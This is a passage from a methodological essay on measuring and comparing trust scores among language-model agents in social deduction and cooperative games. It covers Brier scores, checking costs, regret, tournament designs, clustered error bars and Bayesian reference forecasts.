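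Agents' reported trust did influence their votes. Among proposals that met the voter's minimum, agents accepted those from agents they trusted 9 to 40 percentage points more often than those from agents they distrusted. But they mostly failed to infer from their distrust that if the saboteur is going to reject a deal, every honest agent has a veto. Many negotiations failed because one hard bargainer rejected a deal that all four honest agents could have accepted. That agent had usually identified the saboteur, but it recognised in only 0.8% of cases that its own vote was decisive.

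### Questionnaires, investments and persuasion

Trust can also look inconsistent because researchers use the word for several things. In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues compared three measures of trust in conversations between two copies of the same model (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 or DeepSeek-V3). They tried 24 ways of building trust, including small talk, prewritten friendly conversations and a prompt describing the partner as a long-time collaborator. They then measured trust by giving the model a psychological questionnaire about its partner, offering it investments that depended on the partner's generosity, or having the partner argue against one of its opinions.

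The questionnaire results did not predict the investment or persuasion results well. For example, the ways of building trust that most increased reported faith in the partner tended to increase medium-sized investments least, with a rank correlation of −0.54. Results on the two persuasion tasks correlated with each other at 0.88. The friendly context made models easier to persuade even though the partner's arguments were the same.

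I don't think this is strong evidence against asking for probabilities. One question, for instance, was whether the model felt secure because its partner would never let it down. The partner had done nothing that settled this, so the answer couldn't be checked against an outcome. The correlations also compare ways of building trust, averaged over three models, so they don't show whether an individual agent invests more in the partners it trusts more. But the study does make it risky to use a general trust rating to predict whether an agent will resist manipulation.

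### What agents pay to check

An agent that trusts a teammate should be less willing to pay to check the teammate's work. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measures this in an escape game for four agents. Each agent solves one of four puzzles, and somebody has to volunteer the complete password. A wrong password kills the volunteer, and if nobody volunteers, a random agent dies. Checking another agent's puzzle costs one of the four coins each agent starts with. Three agents run on the model being tested, and the fourth follows a script that sets when it makes mistakes.

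Some models check often regardless of what their teammates do, so Chen compares each model with a version of itself with no memory of earlier games. The table shows the results when the scripted teammate was always right.

| Model | Checks per game without memory | Checks per game with memory | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 73% |
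| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 58% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 8% |

The raw counts of checks would have been misleading, because Sonnet changed its behaviour more than GPT-5.4-mini did after learning that its team was reliable, but still checked more often.

These counts include checks on every teammate, so they measure trust in the team as a whole. Chen measures trust in one agent by the share of checks aimed at it. After the scripted teammate made a mistake in the first game, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at that teammate, compared with 7% without memory. Opus kept its share at about 25% and spread its checks across the team. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the scripted teammate after mistakes in two consecutive games, but only 24% when the two mistakes were further apart.

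Spending on checks is harder to fake than a number, but it depends on prices. Suppose a check costs c and always finds a mistake that would otherwise cost L. An agent with trust T should pay for the check if

(1 − T)L > c,

or in other words if T is below 1 − c/L. If a check costs 1 and a mistake costs 10, the threshold is 0.90. If a mistake costs 100, it is 0.99. An agent with a trust of 0.95 should skip the check in the first case and pay for it in the second. Its opinion of its teammate is the same in both.

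### Is the agent relying on others sensibly?

More checking isn't always safer. In Chen's games with an unreliable teammate, Gemini 2.5 Flash checked most and survived least, and 99% of its deaths happened because nobody volunteered. To judge whether a particular check is worthwhile, a researcher needs to know what the agent would give up by making it and what it could learn.

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) uses 324 scenarios, each with three decisions about whether to rely on, check or help an imperfect partner. Each scenario specifies enough to calculate the best action at every decision. An agent's *regret* is how much worse its expected result is after its choice than after the best action, assuming that it acts perfectly afterwards. GPT-5.6 Sol made all three decisions correctly in 96.9% of scenarios, and the other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%.

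Many of the mistakes were tests that cost more than they saved. In one scenario, a test cost 0.30 and reduced later losses by only 0.046, but six of the seven models bought it. Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of the 32 scenarios where the best first step was not to test anyone. But in 15 other scenarios, where it was worth accepting a slightly higher cost at first to see how a partner performed, Sonnet did so only once. Counting only the tests it bought would miss these errors and make Sonnet look simply cautious.

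For 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities that followed from the rules and the evidence. No other forecast based on the same evidence would have a better expected Brier score. Claude Haiku 4.5 then corrected six of its eight mistakes but made five new ones, while GPT-6 Luna corrected four of six and made three new ones. Models can therefore make poor decisions even when they have good estimates of reliability.

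### Why a villager may vote against her second suspect

Suppose seven players are alive in a game of Werewolf and a villager gives Red a suspicion of 0.7, Blue 0.4 and Green 0.05. Three of the others will vote for Blue and three for Green. If she votes for Red, Blue and Green tie and nobody leaves. If she votes for Blue, the village has a 40% chance of removing a werewolf.

Voting out the wrong player also does more harm in some cases than in others. A player who claims to be the Seer may be the most suspicious, but if her claim is true, removing her deprives the village of its best source of information. A villager might reasonably vote for a slightly less suspicious player whose death would matter less. A villager might also vote for someone early to see who defends him.

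The share of votes that match an agent's top suspect is hard to interpret without knowing what else happened in the game. In 30 Mafia games, Karpov found that 86.3% of votes matched, compared with 23.5% for random voting, which is good evidence that agents' votes are connected to their suspicions. In the Werewolf games of Gao and colleagues, agents' actions matched the top recommendation from their belief summary only about 21% of the time, but the summaries may have influenced play without producing an exact match.

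### Which measure to report alongside the Brier score

For a social deduction game, I would also ask each agent privately, "If your vote alone decided whether Red leaves, would you remove him?" The agent then doesn't have to consider how others will vote. Asking the question with several thresholds, as Smolin and Wilder do, shows whether the agent acts on the number it reports or only on how it ranks its suspects. I would still report the actual votes, because a large difference between them and the private answers suggests tactics or group pressure.

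Other purposes need other measures.

| What the researcher wants to know | Measure to report with the Brier score |
|---|---|
| Does the reported number reflect what guides the agent's decisions? | How well it predicts decisions the agent makes in separate conversations |
| Does the group benefit from what its members know? | Results with real trust scores, compared with fixed or random ones |
| How much does an agent rely on one particular teammate? | Spending on checks of that teammate, compared with the same model without memory |
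| Is that reliance sensible? | Regret |
| Can a trusted partner mislead the agent? | How often the agent adopts false claims, with the same arguments from trusted and distrusted partners |

Regret is the most informative of these measures for decisions, but Chu and Huang could calculate it only because they had written all the rules and costs. In Werewolf, the value of a vote depends on how the other players will respond. A researcher could estimate it by replaying the rest of the game many times after each possible vote, but the estimate would depend on which models played the other seats.

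## How can a study make its trust scores comparable with others?

An agent's Brier score depends on its opponents, the length of the game and the available evidence, as well as its judgement. Researchers can hold some of these factors constant and measure others well enough for readers to account for them.

### Use the same opponents for every model

Song and colleagues point out that most studies of social strategy games rely on self-play, in which one model plays every seat. A model that lies well then worsens its own villagers' scores. In the earlier example, this made a newer model's villagers look worse than an older model's, although they were better at noticing contradictions. The table shows the villagers' average Brier scores if each model also plays against the other.

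| Villagers | Against the older model's impostors | Against the newer model's impostors |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0.080 | 0.117 |
| Newer model | 0.052 | 0.102 |

Self-play produces only two of the scores, 0.080 and 0.102, but the full table shows that the newer model's villagers do better against either set of impostors.

*SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) avoids this problem with a tournament. Ten models play 22 games, including Werewolf, and no model plays against itself. In the hidden-role games, one model fills every seat on one side and another fills every seat on the other. Each pair of models swaps sides, so that both play each side equally often. Each model also gets a separate rating for each side. In Resistance, where hidden spies sabotage missions, Qwen2.5-3B had a middling rating as a spy (1050, where the average is 1000) but the lowest of the ten when playing against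 spies (603). These ratings are based on wins, but the same schedule would work for trust scores.

A tournament between ten models needs 90 pairings. A study can use fewer by testing every model against the same set of impostors, as Shindo and colleagues did when they compared the Brier scores of crewmates playing against GPT-OSS-120B. The drawback is that a model may be good at detecting one impostor's lies but bad at detecting those of others.

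Two studies suggest that it matters whether the deceivers are people or language models, but they disagree about which deceive better. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4-Turbo read Mafia transcripts and pick out the mafiosi. It did worse on 35 games played by GPT-4o agents than on games played by people, which suggests that the agents were better at hiding. In *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025) used Avalon, a game in which good players try to keep hidden evil players off their quests. Their program became less confident about roles when the evil players were human, and they concluded that people deceive better than language models do. The games, models and judges all differed, so both conclusions may be right.

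Recorded games make trust scores comparable because every model reads the same lies. Yang and colleagues tested their models on the same 1,224 messages, and anyone can now test another model on them. Researchers studying live play could also test their models on a few dozen shared recordings to link their results to other studies. Later models may have seen public recordings and roles in training, so it would be sensible to keep some private.

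### Score each round and count each game once

In eight-player Werewolf, the six players on the village's side each judge seven others, which gives 42 reports before the first night. After a night killing and a vote that removes an innocent player, the four who remain each judge five others, which gives 20. The base rate of werewolves among the players being judged also rises from 2/7 to 2/5. A researcher should therefore score each round against its own base rate and include only targets whose roles are still hidden. Players whose roles the moderator has revealed are easy to judge, so including them would improve every late-round score.

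Long games supply more reports and tend to be more difficult. Rahimirad and colleagues found that when their program was uncertain in round 3 of Avalon, the game was more likely to reach round 5. Suppose half of all games last two rounds, with an average Brier score of 0.05, and half last five rounds, with an average of 0.20. If every round supplies the same number of reports, the average over reports is 0.157, while the average over games is 0.125. *CSP4SDG* (Xu, Meng and colleagues) averages over the rounds of each game, then over games, which gives every game equal weight.

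Scores for separate rounds can still mislead, because the easy games end first. Suppose 60 of 100 games are easy, with a score of 0.10 in round 1, and end before round 3. The other 40 have a score of 0.25 in round 1 and 0.20 in round 3. The overall score rises from 0.16 to 0.20, so the observers seem to have got worse, although they improved on the 40 games that lasted. A study can avoid this by comparing scores from rounds 1 and 3 for those 40 games only.

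### Why 20,000 reports may be worth fewer than 1,000

Errors in reports from the same game are correlated because the reports depend on the same events, so another report from that game adds less information than one from a new game. For example, if a werewolf convincingly claims to be the Seer, several villagers may believe it and repeat the mistake at every later probe.

Suppose a study has 100 games with 200 reports each, and the squared errors within a game have a correlation of 0.1. With n reports in total, m per game and a correlation of ρ, the number of independent reports that would be equally informative is

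n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 20,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1) = 20,000 / 20.9 ≈ 957.

The true margin of error is √20.9, or about 4.6, times as wide as it would be for 20,000 independent reports.

Asking more questions in each game barely helps, because 100 games with this correlation can't give more information than 100/0.1, or 1,000, independent reports. Collecting only 20 reports per game still gives the equivalent of 690. Spreading the original 20,000 reports over 200 games gives the equivalent of 1,835, so it is better to play more games and ask fewer questions in each.

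*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that account for such clusters. It describes them as a "sliding scale" that runs from counting each report in full, when reports within a game are unrelated, to counting the whole game as one report, when they are perfectly correlated. Many evaluations don't make this adjustment. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical language model evaluations report standard errors that are 40% to 60% too small.

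The simplest remedy is to resample whole games:

1. Draw 100 games at random from the 100 in the study, allowing repeats, and keep every report from each game drawn.
2. Calculate the Brier score, the base-rate score and the skill score for this new set.
3. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

*evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes a function that resamples clusters in this way. If ten models judge the same 100 recorded games, there are only 100 games to resample, not 1,000. The interval doesn't account for how the score might change with different opponents. If one model played every impostor, the interval shows only how much the score might vary in more games against that model.

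Another approach is to model the correlation. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) treats each score as the sum of an overall average, an effect of the model, an effect of the cluster (here, the game) and noise. If the game effects have variance τ² and the noise has variance σ², the within-game correlation is τ²/(τ² + σ²). Unlike resampling, this approach assumes the same correlation in every game, which is doubtful when one lie fools everybody in one game and nobody lies well in the next.

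### Pair the games

When two models play or judge the same games, the researcher can subtract one model's score from the other's in each game and analyze the differences. Suppose each model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 across games, and the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.6. With 100 games, the standard error of the difference is 0.009 if the researcher pairs the scores by game and 0.014 if not. Without pairing, the same precision would take 250 games per model.

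Live games can share only their starting conditions. A seed is a number that fixes the program's random choices, such as who gets which role. Gao and colleagues used the same 200 seeds with and without belief summaries in the agents' prompts. On 58 seeds the village won only with the summaries, on 21 it won only without them, and on the other 121 the same side won both times. The correlation between paired results, calculated from these counts, is only about 0.10, and pairing cut the standard error of the difference in win rates from 4.5 to 4.2 percentage points. The gain was small, presumably because two games with the same seed diverge as soon as one agent says something different.

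Pairing should help much more with recorded games, because every model reads the same words. It removes the variation in scores that comes from the questions, which can be large. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) found that in ordinary forecasting, the question accounted for 85.2% of the variation in seven models' Brier scores and the model for only 0.5%.

### What each seat already knows

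The base-rate forecast for an observer has to include what she knows from her role. Xu and colleagues' paper shows how easily a reference forecast can leave this knowledge out. Their program infers exact roles, and one of their measures is the average probability it gives to each player's true role. They calculate this average separately for each seat, counting the player's own role as known.

In six-player Avalon, Merlin is a good player who knows which two players are evil. Xu and colleagues give 0.40 as the chance level for Merlin, which is right for somebody who knows only her own role. But Merlin can divide the other five players into two evil and three good. If she then guesses within each group according to the number of players with each role, her expected score is

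(1 + 2 × 1/2 + 1/3 + 2 × 2/3) / 6 = 0.61.

The terms are for Merlin herself, the two evil players, Percival and the two Loyal Servants. In its strictest setting, the program scored 0.63 from Merlin's perspective. Nearly all of its large apparent advantage over a score of 0.40 comes from what Merlin knew before the game began.

### What a perfect reasoner would say

Besides the base-rate forecast, a study can compare an observer's score with an estimate of the best possible score. The estimate is the score a Bayesian reasoner would get by starting from the game's rules and updating every probability with Bayes' rule.

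Rahimirad and colleagues give a puzzle that shows the difference. Two of five players are evil. Alice and Bob go on a quest that fails, and then Carol and Dave go on another that also fails. Each pair must contain one evil player, so Eve is innocent and the other four each have a 0.5 probability of being evil. In their test, the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1 failed to work this out. The answer quoted in the paper gives everybody 0.5, including Eve.

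| Observer | Suspicion of Eve | Suspicion of each other player | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everybody 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Base-rate forecast | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Bayesian reasoner | 0 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

The best expected score on this evidence is 0.20. An observer who scored 0.22 would have made half of the possible improvement on the base-rate forecast's 0.24, although her skill score would be only 0.08. The share of the possible improvement is easier to compare between games than the skill score is, but it becomes unstable when weak evidence leaves little room for improvement.

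The earlier formula for the expected score, (p − q)² + q(1 − q), still applies if p is the observer's answer and q is the Bayesian probability. The first term is her own error, and the second is uncertainty that nobody with the same information could remove. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (*ForecastBench-Sim*, 2026) use only the first term, which they call the excess Brier score. They pause a computer simulation, ask language models to forecast what happens next, and then run the simulation onwards 1,000 times to estimate the true probabilities. In a strategy game similar to Civilization, none of the 24 models beat the base-rate forecast, which had an excess score of 0.074 against 0.103 for the best model. In a city simulator, 17 of the 24 models beat the base-rate forecast.

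In cooperative tasks, researchers could use replays to estimate a true probability. For example, if an observer must predict whether a partner will solve a problem, the researcher can have the partner attempt it 1,000 times and compare the observer's trust score with the share of correct answers. This doesn't work for a hidden role, because the role is the same in every replay.

### A Bayesian reference in poker

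Poker is easier to analyse than Werewolf because the probabilities of the cards are known. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, asked Llama-3.1-70B what hand its opponent held in two-player poker and collected 1,084 answers. They compared each answer with two calculations, one based only on the cards and another that also used what the opponent's actions revealed.

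The model's answers were closer to the calculation that ignored the opponent's actions. Its answers did change during play, but the changes were three to six times too large and almost unrelated to the strength of the evidence (a correlation of about 0.06). The model also gave "trash" hands a probability of 17%, compared with 66% in the reference.

Ilanyan and Jain measured the distance between whole probability distributions rather than Brier scores, but their averages can be roughly converted. If the reference is right, a gap of 49 percentage points adds at least 0.49², or 0.24, to the model's expected Brier score for whether the opponent has a trash hand. Always answering 66% would score about 0.22 in total, which is less than the model's avoidable error alone.

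The card-only reference follows from the rules, but the other reference depends on assumptions about how the opponent plays. If he bluffs more than the researchers assume, his large bet is weaker evidence of a good hand. This problem is much worse in Werewolf, because a researcher would need the probability that a werewolf, rather than a villager, would make each remark.

### What CSP4SDG and GRAIL can supply

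CSP4SDG, a program by Xu and colleagues, handles the part of this problem that needs no assumptions about honesty. It lists every assignment of roles and discards those that public events rule out. In its strict setting, it weights the remaining assignments equally, which gives the right answer to the puzzle about Alice and Eve.

Equal weights are only an approximation in general. Suppose only the first quest has failed, and each evil player on a quest makes it fail with a probability of 0.7. Alice is in four of the seven possible evil pairs, so the strict method gives her a 4/7 (0.57) probability of being evil. But the quest was more likely to fail if Alice and Bob were both evil, so that pair should get more weight, which raises the exact probability to 0.59.

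The program's other settings are riskier references because they use what players say. They give heavy weight to assignments in which players' claims are true, so a convincing liar can mislead the program as well as the villagers. The paper's main results come from games in which no good player made an explicitly false claim about a role. In Mafia, using public information, the strict setting had an accuracy of 0.70 and the best of the others 0.73, where chance was 0.68. A language model that read the whole chat had an accuracy of 0.56. Xu and colleagues call their probabilities calibrated but report only accuracy, so the program's Brier score is unknown.

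GRAIL, the program by Rahimirad and colleagues, uses a neural network trained on more than 100,000 human games of Avalon to estimate how likely each player is to be evil, given the teams, votes and quest results. A second calculation combines these estimates with the rule that exactly two players are evil. A language model then uses the chat to classify whether suspicion of each player should rise, fall or stay the same. With the chat turned off, GRAIL is a useful comparison for an observer who hears everything, because it shows how much someone could infer without the chat.

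GRAIL's beliefs don't achieve the best possible Brier score, even though it plays well. Teams that included three GRAIL agents won 67% of 15 games against human opponents, compared with 27% for teams with three agents running on o4-mini. The score falls short partly because of how GRAIL calculates its beliefs. Suppose three role assignments remain, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and Red is evil only in the first. The probability that Red is evil is 0.4, but GRAIL compares the most likely assignment in which Red is evil with the most likely one in which he is not, which gives 0.4/(0.4 + 0.3), or about 0.57. The researchers also chose by hand how much the chat can change a belief, and they left out special roles such as Merlin.

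The strict setting of CSP4SDG is the best starting point for comparing trust scores across studies, because any two researchers with the same rules and event log will get the same numbers from it. An observer can legitimately score better than it by listening well, but one who scores worse has failed to use the public facts.

### Can difficulty adjustment help?

Forecasting benchmarks face a similar problem when forecasters answer different questions. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe the solution used by ForecastBench, which tests language models on real events. It assumes that a forecaster's score on a question is the sum of an effect of the forecaster, an effect of the question and noise. It estimates these effects from all the forecasts together, except on questions from prediction markets, where the market's own Brier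 score measures the difficulty. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes the adjustment, which is

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty.

If a forecaster scores 0.25 on a question with a difficulty of 0.30, and the average difficulty is 0.18, the adjusted score is 0.13.

The method works well for recorded games, where each target at each probe is a question that many models can answer. It can correct for models that refuse to answer some questions, or for studies that use different parts of the same collection. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) uses a simpler version that subtracts the average Brier score of all systems that answered the question.

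The adjustment fails in self-play because each game involves a single model. Good scores may come from perceptive villagers or clumsy impostors, and there is no way to calculate which. A tournament makes it possible to estimate separate effects for each model's villagers and impostors, but these effects may not be additive. In the table of older and newer models, the newer villagers are ahead by 0.028 against the older impostors but by only 0.015 against the newer ones.

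Adjusting scores for a game's difficulty is harder in live play, because good observers can make their own games easier. A villager whose questions expose a contradiction improves everybody's score. If the adjustment treats that game as an easy one, she loses credit for making it easier.

Two studies with no games in common could be linked through a model that took part in both. ForecastBench makes such links. In its 2025 results, GPT-4.5 shared no questions with the superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, so Bastani and colleagues inferred the gap between them through other models. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment objects that this is extrapolation rather than a direct comparison. Good Judgment is the superforecasters' own company and may not be impartial, but Bastani and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation.

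Suppose model A scores 0.17 in a study where the shared model scores 0.20, and model B scores 0.04 in a study where the shared model scores 0.06. A beats the shared model by 0.03 and B by 0.02, so the additive method ranks A first. But A's error is 15% lower than the shared model's and B's is 33% lower, so B ranks first by proportion. The ranking depends on whether we assume that differences or proportions are the right comparison, and neither study can test that assumption.

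Whatever adjustment a study uses, it should also publish the ordinary Brier score. In March 2026, ForecastBench's leaderboard switched to an index equal to 100 × (1 − the square root of the average adjusted score). For a single unadjusted forecast, the index is 100 minus 100 times the absolute error, which rewards rounding the forecast to 0 or 1. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, acknowledged the technical problem after a reader raised it and said the problem doesn't affect the ranking.

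### What to report

Researchers who publish every individual report, labelled by game, round, observer and target, let others recalculate the results in whatever way a comparison requires. The paper itself should state:

- the outcome that the trust scores predict, and how the researcher coded it
- the exact wording of the probe, including whether agents saw their earlier answers
- when in each round the probe took place, and which roles players already knew
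- which observers' answers count, and which models played the impostors
- the base rate for each seat in each round
- the Brier score and the skill score, with each game weighted equally
- the miscalibration and discrimination terms, and how the researcher grouped the answers to calculate them
- how often impostors received more suspicion than honest players, compared within the same round of the same game
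- the number of games, and a 95% interval from resampling whole games
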